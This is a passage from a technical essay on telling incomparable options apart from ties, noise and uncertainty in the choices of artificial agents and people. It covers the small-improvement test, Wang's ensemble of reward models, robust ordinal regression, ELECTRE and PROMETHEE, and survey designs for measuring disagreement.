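An interval order allows for this. Each option occupies an interval on one scale, from a lower end L to an upper end R, and the chooser prefers X to Y only if all of X's interval lies above all of Y's. Unlike in a semiorder, where every interval has the same length, the lengths can differ, so B's interval might be wide enough to overlap those of all three versions of A.

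A theorem that Peter Fishburn proved in 1970 shows which patterns of preference no set of intervals can produce. It gives a stronger, two-sided test: improve A and compare it with the original B, then improve B and compare it with the original A. Suppose the chooser prefers each improved route to its own original, but does not prefer improved A to B or improved B to A. If every route had an interval, these four findings would mean that

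- L(improved A) > R(A)
- L(improved B) > R(B)
- L(improved A) ≤ R(B)
- L(improved B) ≤ R(A)

Together they imply

L(improved A) ≤ R(B) < L(improved B) ≤ R(A) < L(improved A)

which is impossible, because no number is smaller than itself. No single scale with thresholds can explain the choices, even if the threshold differs from option to option.

The agent with a weight of 0.48 and a threshold of 1 fails this test, as it should. If B's safety rises by 2.2, B's score rises from 5.6 to about 6.74, which is 1.34 above A's, so the agent prefers the improved B. The agent that prefers a route only if it scores higher at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 passes, because neither improved route does so until its score has risen by more than 2.5.

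The two-sided test also has a weakness: it assumes that an option is equally vague in every comparison, but improvements within one objective may be easier to notice than differences across objectives. The improved A differs from the original A only in speed, so the agent has one pair of numbers to compare, whereas the improved A differs from B in both speed and safety. For example, an agent with a single weight of 0.5 might notice any difference between routes that differ on one objective, but miss differences of up to half a point between routes that differ on two. If the tester raises A's speed by 0.5, and then B's safety by 0.5, each improved route scores 5.75 against 5.5 for the other's original version. The agent notices neither advantage, so it passes the two-sided test even though A and B are exactly tied.

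With an artificial agent, the tester can often check whether poor discrimination causes the insensitive band by making the comparison more precise, for example by lowering the temperature, averaging more runs or giving the agent more time to plan. The band should shrink if poor discrimination causes it, but stay the same width if it comes from a range of acceptable weights. This check is much harder to run on people.

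### What choices alone can establish

Wang presents the small-improvement test as the traditional indicator of incomparability, but doubts that any study of choices can identify it. He argues that incomparability is a matter of conceptual and normative reflection, and that choice behaviour alone cannot clearly distinguish it from equality or uncertainty. Eliaz and Ok (2006) are more optimistic in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, arguing that an observer may be able to tell from a person's choices whether they are indifferent between two options or indecisive, meaning unable to rank them.

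Their method compares each option with third options. A person is indifferent between two options only if every other option compares in the same way with both. A and A′ meet this condition, since E beats both and neither beats B. A and B do not, because E beats A but not B. However, the method needs suitable third options. If the records contained only choices between A and B, there would be no evidence against indifference. The tester creates the missing third option by improving a route.

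Eliaz and Ok also had to relax the weak axiom of revealed preference, a standard rule of rational choice. Under this rule, if a person would accept A when B is available, they must also accept A from any menu that contains it and from which they would accept B. Someone who finds A and B incomparable would accept either when they are the only options. If the menu also includes E, which is better than A but not better than B, they would still accept B but not A. These choices are sensible, but they break the rule. Under the weaker rule, A has to be acceptable only if, for each acceptable option in the menu, the person would accept A from some menu containing that option. A does not meet this condition because the person would not accept it when E is available.

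In *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022) apply these ideas to choices that vary from one occasion to the next. They count an option as acceptable if the person picks it with a probability above zero. Suppose a robot splits its choices between B and A, and between B and E, but always takes E over A. Indifference cannot explain this pattern, because if B were equal to both A and E, then A and E would be equal too. Indecisiveness can explain it, provided the choices from larger menus also fit. For example, with all three routes available, the robot should sometimes take B, sometimes E and never A.

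Ok and Tserenjigmid stress that their conditions are necessary but not sufficient. A chooser that picks every option at least occasionally, such as a robot with noisy choices, trivially passes the test for indifference. With a weight of 0.5 and a temperature of 1, the robot picks D over A about 2 per cent of the time, which under the test is consistent with indifference between them. In practice, a tester would have to count very low frequencies as zero, and the results would then depend on the cut-off.

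The paper offers another explanation for such choosers, experimentation, in which a person has a complete ranking but sometimes tries lower-ranked options. That person should still choose higher-ranked options at least as often as lower-ranked ones. If the robot chooses B exactly half the time against A and against E, but chooses E more often than A both when only those two are available and when all three are, experimentation cannot explain its choices. This test is more useful for noisy agents because it uses how often they choose each option. But no finite number of runs can establish an exactly even split, so the tester needs a margin, as in the equivalence test for ties.

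A result by Ok and Tserenjigmid supports Wang. In an additive random utility model, each option has one true score, and the chooser adds a random error to each score and picks the option with the highest total. They prove that the choices of any such model can also be read as those of someone with incomplete preferences, so noise and incomparability can both fit the same choices.

The dispute depends on what the tester may assume. The three-route pattern rules out a tie if the agent's standards stay fixed, it notices the improvements, and it always takes a better option when one is available. Wang's claim is too strong on this point. The tester also has to assume that an agent without a preference will sometimes pick each option. A robot that always takes B when its weights disagree would choose B over A, B over E and E over A, as if it ranked B first, E second and A third.

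*Revealed preference and indifferent selection* (Danan, 2006) formalises Savage's test for people who are indifferent but always pick the same option. If an arbitrarily small bonus reverses the choice, the person was indifferent, and if a small enough bonus does not, the person had a strict preference. The proof assumes that people's tastes are complete. It also assumes that they are continuous and never satiated, so that a slightly better option is always close at hand. The test would classify the robot that always takes B as strictly preferring B, because a small improvement to A doesn't reverse its choice. The robot's options are incomparable, but the completeness assumption rules that out.

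Researchers can let people choose several options at once instead of relying on repeated picks. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021) used such choices in a laboratory experiment to separate indifference from indecisiveness.

Wang is right about uncertainty. Suppose one robot accepts every weight from 0.4 to 0.6, and another does not know which of those weights is correct. If both prefer a route only when all the weights favour it, they will make the same choices from every menu. To tell them apart, the tester has to give them information about the weight, which should change only the second robot's choices. Vagueness is no easier to rule out. *The small improvement argument* (2008) contends that the argument fails to distinguish incomparability from indeterminacy caused by vague words such as "better".

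### Small improvements in experiments with people

Philosophers relied on their own intuitions about small improvements until Messerli and Reuter (2016), in *Hard cases of comparison*, tested those intuitions on people recruited online. In one study, 99 people compared a successful career as a lawyer with one as an artist, and 97 others compared careers at two law firms. The researchers then added two days of holiday to one option. In a second study, participants compared doing sports with going out with friends, and one gym with another. The percentages below are for people who at first found neither option better.

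| Choice | Still found neither better after the improvement | Preferred the improved option |
|---|---|---|
| Two law firms | 9.8% | 84.7% |
| Lawyer or artist | 78.6% | 21.4% |
| Two gyms | not given | 77.4% |
| Sports or friends | 60.0% | not given |

The test predicts this contrast if the law firms and gyms were mostly tied and the other pairs were not. But the control weakens the result. Of the 33 people who found neither career better even with the extra holiday, only 20 said being a lawyer with the holiday was better than being one without it. The other 13 may not have cared about two days off. So only about a fifth of the 99 people who compared the two careers gave all three answers the test requires.

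Messerli and Reuter describe those answers as a failure of transitivity, but the answers violate only a stricter principle called negative transitivity. Under this principle, if improved A is not better than B, and B is not better than A, then improved A is not better than A. An agent that requires all its weights to agree violates this principle, but its preferences are still transitive in the ordinary sense. Its answers are not irrational, and a tester should not discard them as errors.

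In *How Not to Characterise a Hard Choice*, Reuter and Messerli (2017) ran a stricter version in which 151 people each named two drinks, events or university courses that they could not rank. They were then offered a 5 per cent discount on one of the two. Neither option was better according to 38 per cent of the people choosing drinks, 37 per cent of those choosing events and 51 per cent of those choosing courses. Among the people who still found neither option better, only 6 of 21 choosing drinks, 3 of 14 choosing events and 17 of 29 choosing courses thought the discounted option was better than the same option at full price.

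Most of the others probably did value a discount. When the researchers asked 103 new people only this control question, between 85 and 91 per cent said the discounted option was better. People who have just answered "neither" may repeat the answer out of habit or inattention, or may want to seem consistent. Asking the control question first, or on a different day, would reduce the problem. The same research also casts doubt on the shortcut of asking whether people would let a coin decide, because they were about as willing to do so for hard choices as for choices between equally good options.

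Messerli and Reuter also tried to measure the width of the insensitive band. They asked 71 people who could not rank careers in law and architecture how many extra days of holiday would settle the choice. The average answer was about nine days (11.4 for law and 7.0 for architecture). They reasoned that if the careers were strictly incomparable, people would choose only for the sake of the holiday, so those who valued holidays more would ask for fewer days. They found almost no correlation between how much people valued holidays and how many days they asked for (−0.07), and concluded that the careers were roughly comparable.

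This is weak evidence against strict incomparability. The sample was small, the scale stopped at 21 days, and participants had no way to answer that no number of days would be enough. Chang also warns that a sweetener such as a beach holiday may be irrelevant to the comparison being tested. Someone comparing careers only by how fulfilling the work is could want the holiday without thinking it made the work more fulfilling. Improvements in speed or safety avoid this problem for the robot because speed and safety are already among its objectives.

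Duffy and Smith describe work in economics by Agranov and Ortoleva, who gave people lists of real-money choices between a sure payment and various lotteries, and let them randomise instead of choosing. Expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk, predicts that someone will randomise in at most one row of a list, where the two options tie. More than 70 per cent of people randomised in two or more rows. Small improvements from one row to the next had not settled their choices, although some people may have liked randomising.

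People may also refuse a bonus because they dislike switching. Sautua randomly assigned gambles to people and offered them a small bonus to switch to another. In some conditions the two gambles were equally risky, and in others their odds were equally unclear. Many people kept their original gamble, and Sautua concluded that fear of regret contributed as much to this inertia as indecisiveness did. Counting everyone who refused the bonus as indecisive would therefore overstate how often people found the gambles incomparable. A tester can reduce this error by offering both options with neither as the default.

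## Comparing options under a range of weights

A developer can use the small-improvement test to infer a range of acceptable weights from an agent's choices. A developer who already has the range can score both options at every acceptable weight and check whether the winner changes. Wang proposes this as a solution to the Identification Problem. The agent would contain several reward models that differ only in the weights they give each objective, and it would report a preference only when all the models rank the options the same way. The proposal is conceptual, and Wang does not test whether it is feasible.

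### The unanimity rule

For a single pair of options, the proposal amounts to the following algorithm:

1. Choose a set of acceptable weights.
2. Calculate both options' weighted scores at each of these weights.
3. If one option scores higher at every weight, report that it is better.
4. If the options score the same at every weight, report a tie.
5. If some weights favour one option and others favour the other, report that the two are incomparable.

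The table applies these steps to the routes for weights from 0.4 to 0.6. The difference is the first route's score minus the second's.

| Pair | Difference | At w = 0.4 | At w = 0.6 | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 10w − 5 | −1 | +1 | Incomparable |
| A and D | 8.5w − 0.5 | +2.9 | +4.6 | A is better |
| A and E | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | E is better |
| A and A′ | 0 | 0 | 0 | Tie |

All four reports are correct for an operator who accepts exactly this range. The Pareto front gives the same result for A and D as for A and B, and entropy can't distinguish A and B from A and A′. The correct report depends on whether the difference between two options changes sign within the range. Wang writes that the models will conflict when the rewards are within a "neighbourhood" of each other, but a small difference is no better a guide here than it was on the Pareto front.

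Checking the two ends of the range is enough because the difference is linear in w. Every weight in between is a mixture of 0.4 and 0.6, so the difference there is the same mixture of the differences at the two ends. If both are positive, so is any mixture of them. With more objectives, the developer checks the corners of the acceptable region. For example, if speed, safety and comfort must each have a weight between 0.2 and 0.5, the region has six corners.

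The shortcut fails when an option leaves later choices open. Suppose the robot first picks a bridge. The north bridge leads to routes A and B, and the south bridge leads only to a route that scores (5.7, 5.7). The north bridge has the value of the better of A and B, which is 6 at weights of 0.4 and 0.6 but only 5.5 at 0.5. The south bridge has a value of 5.7 at every weight, so it is better at 0.5. A detector that checked only the ends of the range would report a clear preference for the north bridge and miss the conflict.

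An agent that stores a separate score for each objective needs only a few extra sums to run the ensemble. Wang expects the ensemble to be slower and use more compute than a single model, which would be true if every reward model were a separate network. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that training separate policies for similar weights means learning similar behaviour twice. The paper instead uses one policy that takes the weights as an input, along with a network that estimates a value for each objective, so the agent can adapt to any linear weighting without retraining. For value functions more complicated than a weighted sum, *Supporting the robust ordinal regression approach to multiple criteria decision aiding* (2021) shows how to calculate the smallest number of functions needed to reproduce every preference and every incomparable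 pair in a given set of options.

### Jurors and sets of utilities

Wang takes the idea from Hájek and Rabinowicz, who compare permissible orderings to the members of a jury. They suggest that a person who feels torn is a little like someone with conflicting jurors in their head. In Wang's version, each reward model is a juror. Most machine learning ensembles settle disagreements by a vote, but here a majority vote would turn an incomparable pair into a clear preference. If the jurors' weights were spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.6, for example, 55 per cent of them would favour E over B, so the vote would rank E above B.

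Economists developed the same structure to describe people whose preferences are incomplete. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, define a multi-representation as a set U of utility functions such that

X is at least as good as Y if and only if u(X) ≥ u(Y) for every u in U

X is then better than Y if this holds in one direction only. The two tie if it holds in both, and are incomparable if it holds in neither. According to McCarthy and colleagues, von Neumann and Morgenstern envisioned such a representation without developing it, and Efe Ok introduced the general concept in 2002. *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2001) shows that preferences over lotteries have a representation of this kind if they satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility other than completeness,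 and the set of prizes meets a technical condition.

Aumann had earlier dropped completeness in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962). McCarthy and colleagues recall that he considered it "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". Cailloux and Destercke explain that his axioms give a weaker link between preference and utility, in one direction only: if X is better than Y, X has the higher utility, but the reverse need not hold. For the robot, a single weight of 0.5 is a utility of this kind. It agrees with every preference that holds throughout the operator's range, but it also puts E above B, 5.6 to 5.5, although the operator finds them incomparable. Detecting incomparable options requires the link in both directions, and therefore the whole set. Aumann (1964) corrected one of the original theorems, which holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preferences.

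These theorems also show when a range of weights can describe an operator fully. McCarthy and colleagues prove that, if the space of options has countably many dimensions, transitive preferences have a multi-representation of linear functions whenever they also satisfy strong independence and a form of continuity. Strong independence means that X is at least as good as Y exactly when a gamble between X and some third option Z is at least as good as the same gamble between Y and Z. The robot's routes have only two dimensions, speed and safety, so if the operator's preferences over average scores meet these conditions, and more of either is always better, a set of weights captures them exactly. An operator who rejects every route with an average safety below 4, however fast it is, violates independence, because mixing in a very safe route can lift an unacceptable one above the limit. To represent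 that operator's view, the developer would need a minimum standard as well as a range of weights.

### How the range affects the number of flags

If neither of two routes dominates the other, they tie at exactly one weight, and the rule flags them as incomparable only if that weight lies inside the range. The table compares three ranges.

| Pair | Weight at which they tie | Range 0.49 to 0.51 | Range 0.4 to 0.6 | Range 0.2 to 0.8 |
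|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.5 | Incomparable | Incomparable | Incomparable |
| E and B | 0.49 | E is better | Incomparable | Incomparable |
| A with a speed of 9, and B | 0.455 | A is better | Incomparable | Incomparable |
| A with a speed of 12, and B | 0.357 | A is better | A is better | Incomparable |
| A and D | 0.059 | A is better | A is better | A is better |

E and B are a borderline case under the narrowest range, because they tie at a weight of 0.49 and E is ahead at every other weight. E is better by the economists' definition, because it is at least as good as B at every weight and the reverse is not true. The pair is incommensurable by Hájek and Rabinowicz's definition, because one permissible ordering ranks them equally and the others rank E higher. Wang's description does not cover such mixed verdicts. The economists' definition is more useful for a robot, since the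 robot has no reason to choose B over E at any acceptable weight.

A rough model gives the overall flag rate. Suppose that the differences in speed and safety between two randomly chosen routes are independent and normally distributed, with the same spread and an average of zero. For a range from a to b, the share of pairs that the rule reports as incomparable is

(arctan((1 − a)/a) − arctan((1 − b)/b)) / 180°

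The share is 1.3 per cent for weights from 0.49 to 0.51, 12.6 per cent for 0.4 to 0.6, 34.4 per cent for 0.2 to 0.8, and 50 per cent for the full range from 0 to 1, which is also the rate of non-dominance. Hayes and colleagues explain that the set of undominated policies depends on which utility functions the designer treats as possible. For a pair of options, non-dominance is therefore the unanimity rule with no limit on the weights.

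Narrowing the range of weights never removes a preference the rule has already found. *Robust Ordinal Regression for Subsets Comparisons with Interactions* (2023) makes the same point about models in which the value of one item can depend on others. When a model and a simplified version of it both fit the known preferences, the simpler one keeps all the predictions of the richer one and may add more. The paper treats this as an advantage of the simpler model, because it can predict more choices. In a detector, the added predictions can also remove correct flags, because a simpler model or a narrower range assumes more about what the operator values, and the assumption may be wrong.

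With more than two options, pairwise comparisons can mark an option as incomparable with the others even though it is never the best. Suppose a middle route scores (5.4, 5.4). It is incomparable with both A and B over the weight range 0.4 to 0.6. But at every weight either A or B scores at least 5.5 and beats it. Cailloux and Destercke describe the philosopher Isaac Levi's rule of E-admissibility, which keeps only options that are best under at least one candidate model. This would drop the middle route. An operator who likes compromises might object, so the developer should be open about whether the agent uses the rule.

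### Exact ties and noisy scores

With two objectives, the rule reports a tie only if the score vectors are identical, because a difference that is linear in the weight and zero at two weights is zero at every weight. Measured scores almost never match exactly. If A and A′ have independent errors of equal size, their measured difference follows the model above. The rule would then report the pair as incomparable 12.6 per cent of the time and rank one above the other the rest of the time, no matter how many episodes the robot ran.

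A usable version puts a confidence interval around the difference at each end of the range. If both intervals lie on the same side of zero, the detector reports a preference, and if they lie on opposite sides, it reports incomparability. If both fall within a margin that the operator considers negligible, it reports a tie. Otherwise, it reports that more data is needed. Once the intervals are very narrow, some pairs will meet two of these conditions. With a margin of 0.2, A and E count both as a tie and as a preference for E, so the developer has to decide which report takes priority.

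The width of the range also determines how much data the detector needs. Suppose single runs have a standard deviation of 1 on each objective and the detector requires a gap of at least two standard errors. At a weight of 0.4, A trails B by 1 point, and five episodes of each route are enough to establish the gap. At 0.49, the gap shrinks to 0.1, and establishing it takes about 400 episodes of each route.

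### Where the range comes from

Everything so far depends on the range being right. Designers can state the range directly. In Wang's example, ethics experts agree with full certainty that several sets of weights are acceptable, so the width of the range has a clear meaning. But if engineers arrive at a range such as 0.4 to 0.6 by trial and error, as they often do with single weights, it is no better justified than a single weight would be.

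A developer can also **elicit** the range by asking the operator to compare B with faster versions of A. If the operator prefers A when its speed is 12, every acceptable weight is above 0.357. If the operator finds neither better when A's speed is 10, some acceptable weights are below 0.417. The lower end of the range is therefore between these values. If the operator gives matching answers when comparing A with safer versions of B, the upper end is between 0.583 and 0.643.

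The remaining uncertainty about the ends is ignorance, and the detector can keep it separate by using two ranges:

- If two options conflict within the inner range, from 0.417 to 0.583, they are incomparable wherever the true ends lie. This is the case for A and B.
- If one option wins throughout the outer range, from 0.357 to 0.643, it is better. A and D are an example.
- If the options conflict only in the outer range, the detector needs another answer. A with a speed of 11 ties with B at 0.385, so that pair belongs here.

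If the operator might have a single correct weight anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, there is no inner range, and the detector cannot report any pair as incomparable. The method still assumes that the operator answers "neither" because the options are incomparable, rather than because they are tied or unfamiliar.

The riskiest approach is to **estimate** the range from past choices, because the method may then report options as incomparable when the correct weight is merely unknown, which is the error it was meant to prevent. Suppose an operator has one correct weight, and a model estimates from a few of their choices that it lies between 0.4 and 0.6. If the developer uses this interval as the weight range, the rule will wrongly report A and B as incomparable. With four times as many choices, the interval might shrink to between 0.45 and 0.55, but the report would still be wrong.

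Past choices do contain some evidence about a real range. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* considers a person who has to name a winner between incomparable options and does so by drawing a slightly different weight each time. If the weights have an average of t and a small standard deviation of τ, the probability of choosing A over B is approximately

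Φ(difference in score at weight t / (τ × |A's lead in speed − A's lead in safety|))

With t = 0.55 and τ = 0.05, this is Φ(0.5 / (0.05 × 10)), or 84 per cent. As with the control in the small-improvement test, a pair without a trade-off distinguishes this pattern from ordinary noise, because the person would never choose A over E but a noisy chooser sometimes would. However, a group of people with different fixed weights would produce the same pattern. A spread also has no natural ends, so the developer would have to pick a cut-off, such as two standard deviations, which would partly determine the flag rate.

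**Robust ordinal regression**, which Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński introduced in 2008, starts from a few preferences that a person has stated. *Explaining robust additive utility models by sequences of preference swaps* (2015) notes that these are usually not enough to determine one utility function, so the cautious approach is to accept only conclusions that hold under every function compatible with them. *Robust Ordinal Regression in case of Imprecise Evaluations* (2012) calls X necessarily preferred to Y if X is at least as good as Y under all compatible functions, and possibly preferred if this holds under at least one.

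Suppose the operator has preferred A with a speed of 10.5 to B, and B with a safety of 10.5 to A. The compatible weights then run from 0.4 to 0.6. A is necessarily preferred to D, but A and B are each only possibly preferred to the other. If the operator then chooses A over B, the compatible weights narrow to between 0.5 and 0.6, and A becomes necessarily preferred to B. For more complicated value functions, *Deck of Cards method for Hierarchical, Robust and Stochastic Ordinal Regression* (2024) finds the necessary and possible preferences by solving linear programmes for each pair. Cailloux and Destercke note that incomparable pairs in this method come from a lack of knowledge, so enough answers could in principle remove them. They add that the candidate models can also allow incomparability, and some flags could then remain however many answers the operator gives. The inner and outer ranges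 apply the same idea to weights.

The closest existing implementations learn a person's utilities from choices in which the person can keep several options, and some of them predate Wang's proposal. *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga, 2023) presents a statistical model that learns both the number of hidden utilities and their values, and that outperformed earlier methods in simulations. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* gives an example with two hidden utilities. The simulated person chose an option with utilities (9.47, 3.05) over one with (7.25, 1.79), but kept both when the alternative had (9.1, 8.88). The model recovered both utilities from 100 such choices, apart from changes of scale that do not affect the choices.

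These hidden utilities could serve as Wang's jurors. But the simulated people followed the choice rule that the model assumed, and real people may not. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) adds that the method works well when the model has at least as many utilities as the person has criteria, but the developer of a real system may not know how many criteria a person has.

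### Robust optimisation

Wang responds to the objection that the ensemble is just robust optimisation by arguing that the two differ in both operation and meaning. In operation, robust optimisation uses continuous ranges of weights, while the ensemble uses a set of precise weights. For a linear score, this distinction does not affect the reports, because two reward models with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 give the same reports as the whole range between them. We therefore cannot tell from an operator's comparisons of routes whether 0.5 is also an acceptable weight.

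The two methods differ in what they calculate from the range. Robust optimisation usually chooses the option with the best worst-case score. For weights from 0.4 to 0.6, the lowest score is 5.0 for A, 5.0 for B and 5.1 for E. A and B therefore tie, and E, a small improvement on A, beats B. Worst-case scores rank every option on a single scale, so they cannot represent incomparability. Replacing the worst-case rule with the unanimity rule would make the calculation the same as Wang's.

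The remaining difference is that robust optimisation assumes one weight is correct but unknown, while Wang assumes that no single weight is correct. Comparing scores cannot show which assumption holds. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) interprets a set of utilities both as a family of complete preferences that must agree and as the possible future tastes of someone unsure of them. It also mentions cases in which the set belongs to several people who act as one decision-maker. A flag from the same calculation could therefore mean incomparability, ignorance or disagreement.

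The assumption does affect what the agent should learn from a new choice. Cailloux and Destercke describe someone who picks one option from three. If the person has a complete ranking, the chosen option is better than the other two. If the person's preferences are incomplete, the choice shows only that neither of the others is better. Suppose the operator picks A over B. If the operator has a complete ranking, the correct weight is at least 0.5, and the detector should stop flagging the pair. If the operator's preferences are incomplete, the operator may have picked A arbitrarily, so the range should stay at 0.4 to 0.6. Wang is right that the two approaches need different treatment, but the difference is in how the agent updates the range, which the developer has to decide before collecting any data.

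### ELECTRE and PROMETHEE

Multi-criteria decision analysis, a field that helps people choose between options with several scores, has older methods that report incomparable pairs without a range of weights. Cailloux and Destercke describe a simplified version of one of them, ELECTRE III. It accepts that X is at least as good as Y only if enough criteria favour X and no criterion triggers a veto, which happens when X is far worse than Y on that criterion. In their example, two of the three criteria are enough, and a deficit of 2 triggers the veto. The option (1, 1, 0) beats (0, 0, 2) on two criteria, but its deficit of 2 on the third triggers the veto. The option (0, 0, 2) wins on only one criterion, so the two are incomparable.

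For the routes, suppose speed and safety count equally, being at least as good on one of them is enough, and a deficit of 4 triggers the veto. A and B are each 5 points behind the other on one objective, so the veto applies in both directions and they are incomparable. The method also ranks A above D and E above A, and ties A with A′. The unanimity rule gave the same results for weights from 0.4 to 0.6.

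The two methods give different results for larger improvements. If A's speed rose to 100, A would beat B at every weight above 0.05, but the veto would still apply because A would still be 5 points less safe. In ELECTRE, no amount of speed makes A better than B. This suits only an operator who thinks no gain in speed can make up for such a loss of safety.

**PROMETHEE**, which Jean-Pierre Brans introduced in the early 1980s, calculates how strongly each option beats the others on average, and how strongly they beat it. In the version that produces a partial ranking, X is better than Y if it does at least as well on both averages and better on one. If each option does better on one average, they are incomparable.

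Suppose the routes are A, B and a middle route that scores (5.5, 5.5). The objectives have equal weight, and only leads of more than 4 points count. A and B each beat the other on one objective, so each averages 0.25 for winning and 0.25 for losing. The middle route never wins or loses by more than 4 points, so both of its averages are zero.

| Pair | Weights from 0.4 to 0.6 | ELECTRE with a veto at 4 | PROMETHEE |
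|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Incomparable | Incomparable | Tie |
| A and the middle route | Incomparable | Tie | Incomparable |

PROMETHEE's results also depend on which other routes are available. With only two options, each option's average for winning equals the other's average for losing, so the averages can never conflict. If the middle route closed, PROMETHEE could not classify A and B as incomparable, even though neither route had changed.

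## Collecting judgements that can show the difference

A weight range has to come from people's answers, but developers cannot tell whether one exists from forced choices stored without a record of who made them. An even split looks the same whether people answered carelessly, held opposite views or had no preference. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that no analysis of such votes can tell these cases apart, and work out what a developer should collect instead.

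### Three quantities behind a split vote

Suppose a delivery firm asks its customers to compare routes A and B. Count an answer of A as +1, an answer of B as −1, and anything else, such as "equal", "neither" or a refusal, as 0. Each customer then has two numbers: m, the average of that customer's answers over many repetitions, and a, the share of those answers that are 0. Three quantities describe the customers as a group:

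- The average direction, μ, is the mean of m. It is positive if customers lean towards A.
- Persistent disagreement, τ, is the variance of m between customers. It leaves out random changes in one customer's answers.
- The non-binary mass, α, is the mean of a, or the overall share of answers that name no winner.

A forced choice turns every 0 into a vote for A or B. If customers without a preference flip a fair coin, the share of votes for A is

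(1 + μ) / 2

This formula contains neither τ nor α, so the votes show only μ. The table compares three groups of customers who all split 50/50.

| Customers | μ | τ | α | Same customer asked twice | Votes if "neither" is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks a side at random each time | 0 | 0 | 0 | Answers match half the time | Half A, half B |
| Half always choose A, half always choose B | 0 | 1 | 0 | Answers always match | Half A, half B |
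| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 0 | 1 | Answers match half the time | All "neither" |

An uneven vote narrows the possibilities, but not by much. A customer's m can be no further from zero than 1 − a, because answers of 0 pull the average towards zero. It follows that

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

Saravanan and colleagues show that every combination within these limits can occur. Suppose 70 per cent of votes go to A, so μ is 0.4. This could happen because 70 per cent of customers always choose A and the rest always choose B, which makes τ 0.84 and α zero. It could also happen because 40 per cent prefer A and the other 60 per cent have no preference and flip coins, which makes α 0.6 and τ 0.24. The firm should personalise its routes in the first case, but in the second it could send everyone along A without going against anyone's preference.

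If two groups produce the same votes but require different responses, any procedure that uses only the votes will choose wrongly at least half the time for at least one of the groups, no matter how many votes are collected.

Assuming a fair coin is optimistic. Suppose nobody has a preference, but 70 per cent pick whichever route comes first on the screen. If route A always comes first, the vote is again 70 to 30, although μ is now zero. When the developer does not know how people choose when they have no preference, even the direction of the average preference is uncertain. Showing the routes in random order removes a bias towards the first position, but not a habit of picking the option that sounds safer.

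### Asking twice and allowing "neither"

The first remedy is to give each person the same forced choice twice. For any one person, the two answers vary independently around m, so their product averages m². Averaging this product over everyone and subtracting μ² gives the covariance between first and second answers, which equals τ, the variance of m.

Counting disagreements gives the same result. Two people disagree with probability (1 − μ²)/2, and one person disagrees with their own earlier answer with probability (1 − μ² − τ)/2, so the difference is τ/2. If different customers disagree about A and B 50 per cent of the time, and individual customers contradict themselves 10 per cent of the time, τ is 0.8 and most of the split comes from lasting differences between customers.

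This calculation depends on the two answers being independent. If people repeat their first answer to seem consistent, a random choice looks like a firm view. The second question should therefore come much later, with the routes in the opposite order. A high τ also does not prove that people hold different values. Customers would disagree just as persistently if some read "better" as "better for me" and others read it as "better for the city".

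The second remedy is to let people decline to name a winner. α is the share who decline, and μ is the share who choose A minus the share who choose B. If 30 per cent choose A, 10 per cent choose B and 60 per cent choose neither, then α is 0.6 and μ is 0.2.

Repeated forced choices cannot distinguish customers who answer at random from those with no preference, because both groups match their earlier answers half the time. Offering a "neither" option separates these groups, but asking only once cannot distinguish random answers from a lasting division among customers.

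Asking the same people twice, with "neither" allowed both times, provides all three quantities and shows whether the same people decline each time. If 60 per cent of customers always decline and the others never do, most customers probably have a settled view that neither route is better. If every customer declines on a random 60 per cent of occasions, the answers are weaker evidence about the routes and may reflect how attentive people were that day.

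### A test on artificial data

Saravanan and colleagues tested the remedies on 360 artificial questions. A third had low τ and low α (0.02 each), so the right response was to average out the noise. Another third had a τ of 0.35, which called for personalisation. The final third had an α of 0.35, which called for richer questions or for holding back. The researchers gave all three groups the same values of μ so that forced votes could not be used to tell them apart. Each question had 512 anonymous forced votes, plus between 2 and 64 repeated pairs and the same number of answers with "neither" allowed. The rule for choosing a response used a threshold of 0.15 for both τ and α.

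With forced votes alone, the rule always gave the same response and was right for a third of the questions. Adding only repeats, or only the "neither" option, could raise this to two-thirds at most, because the rule still could not give one of the three responses. It recovered all three reliably only when both were added.

The test confirms the algebra, but it could hardly have failed, since the simulated people behaved exactly as the theory assumes. It is more useful for estimating how many answers to collect. With 16 answers per question, the rule would miss a true α of 0.35 less than 5 per cent of the time. Repeats require much more data. With 16 pairs, the standard error of τ is about 0.25, so the rule would misclassify pure noise as lasting disagreement on roughly 30 per cent of the noisy questions. With 64 pairs, the figure would still be roughly 15 per cent.

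A larger problem for a detector is that α doesn't distinguish ties from incomparability. If customers all thought A and A′ were equally good and found A and B incomparable, they would answer "neither" for both pairs, and α would be 1 each time. Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge this and show that a fourth answer solves it in principle. If people can choose "equal" or "incomparable" instead of "neither", the share giving each answer is the quantity the detector needs. Another solution is to keep the single "neither" option and ask again after slightly improving one of the options, such as by replacing A with E. Both solutions require people to notice when they have no preference and to report it honestly.

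### When people may decline to choose

People sometimes put off a choice when they like both options. Shafir, Simonson and Tversky illustrated this with a story about the economist Thomas Schelling, who went to buy an encyclopedia, found two attractive ones and left with neither. He would have bought either if it had been the only one in the shop.

In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) tested whether forcing a choice makes people less consistent. They picked five headsets with similar prices but different strengths. For example, one was wireless but from a little-known brand. Participants saw all 26 possible menus of two to five headsets. One group had to choose from every menu, while the other could answer "I'm not choosing now". Each person then made a final choice from one randomly selected menu, and one person in four received the headset they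 chose.

In the second of two experiments, winners started with £8, lost 50p if they had deferred on the selected menu, and lost £6 if they had chosen a headset and then changed their mind. People with a clear preference therefore had no reason to defer, and the possible £6 loss gave everyone else a good reason not to choose carelessly.

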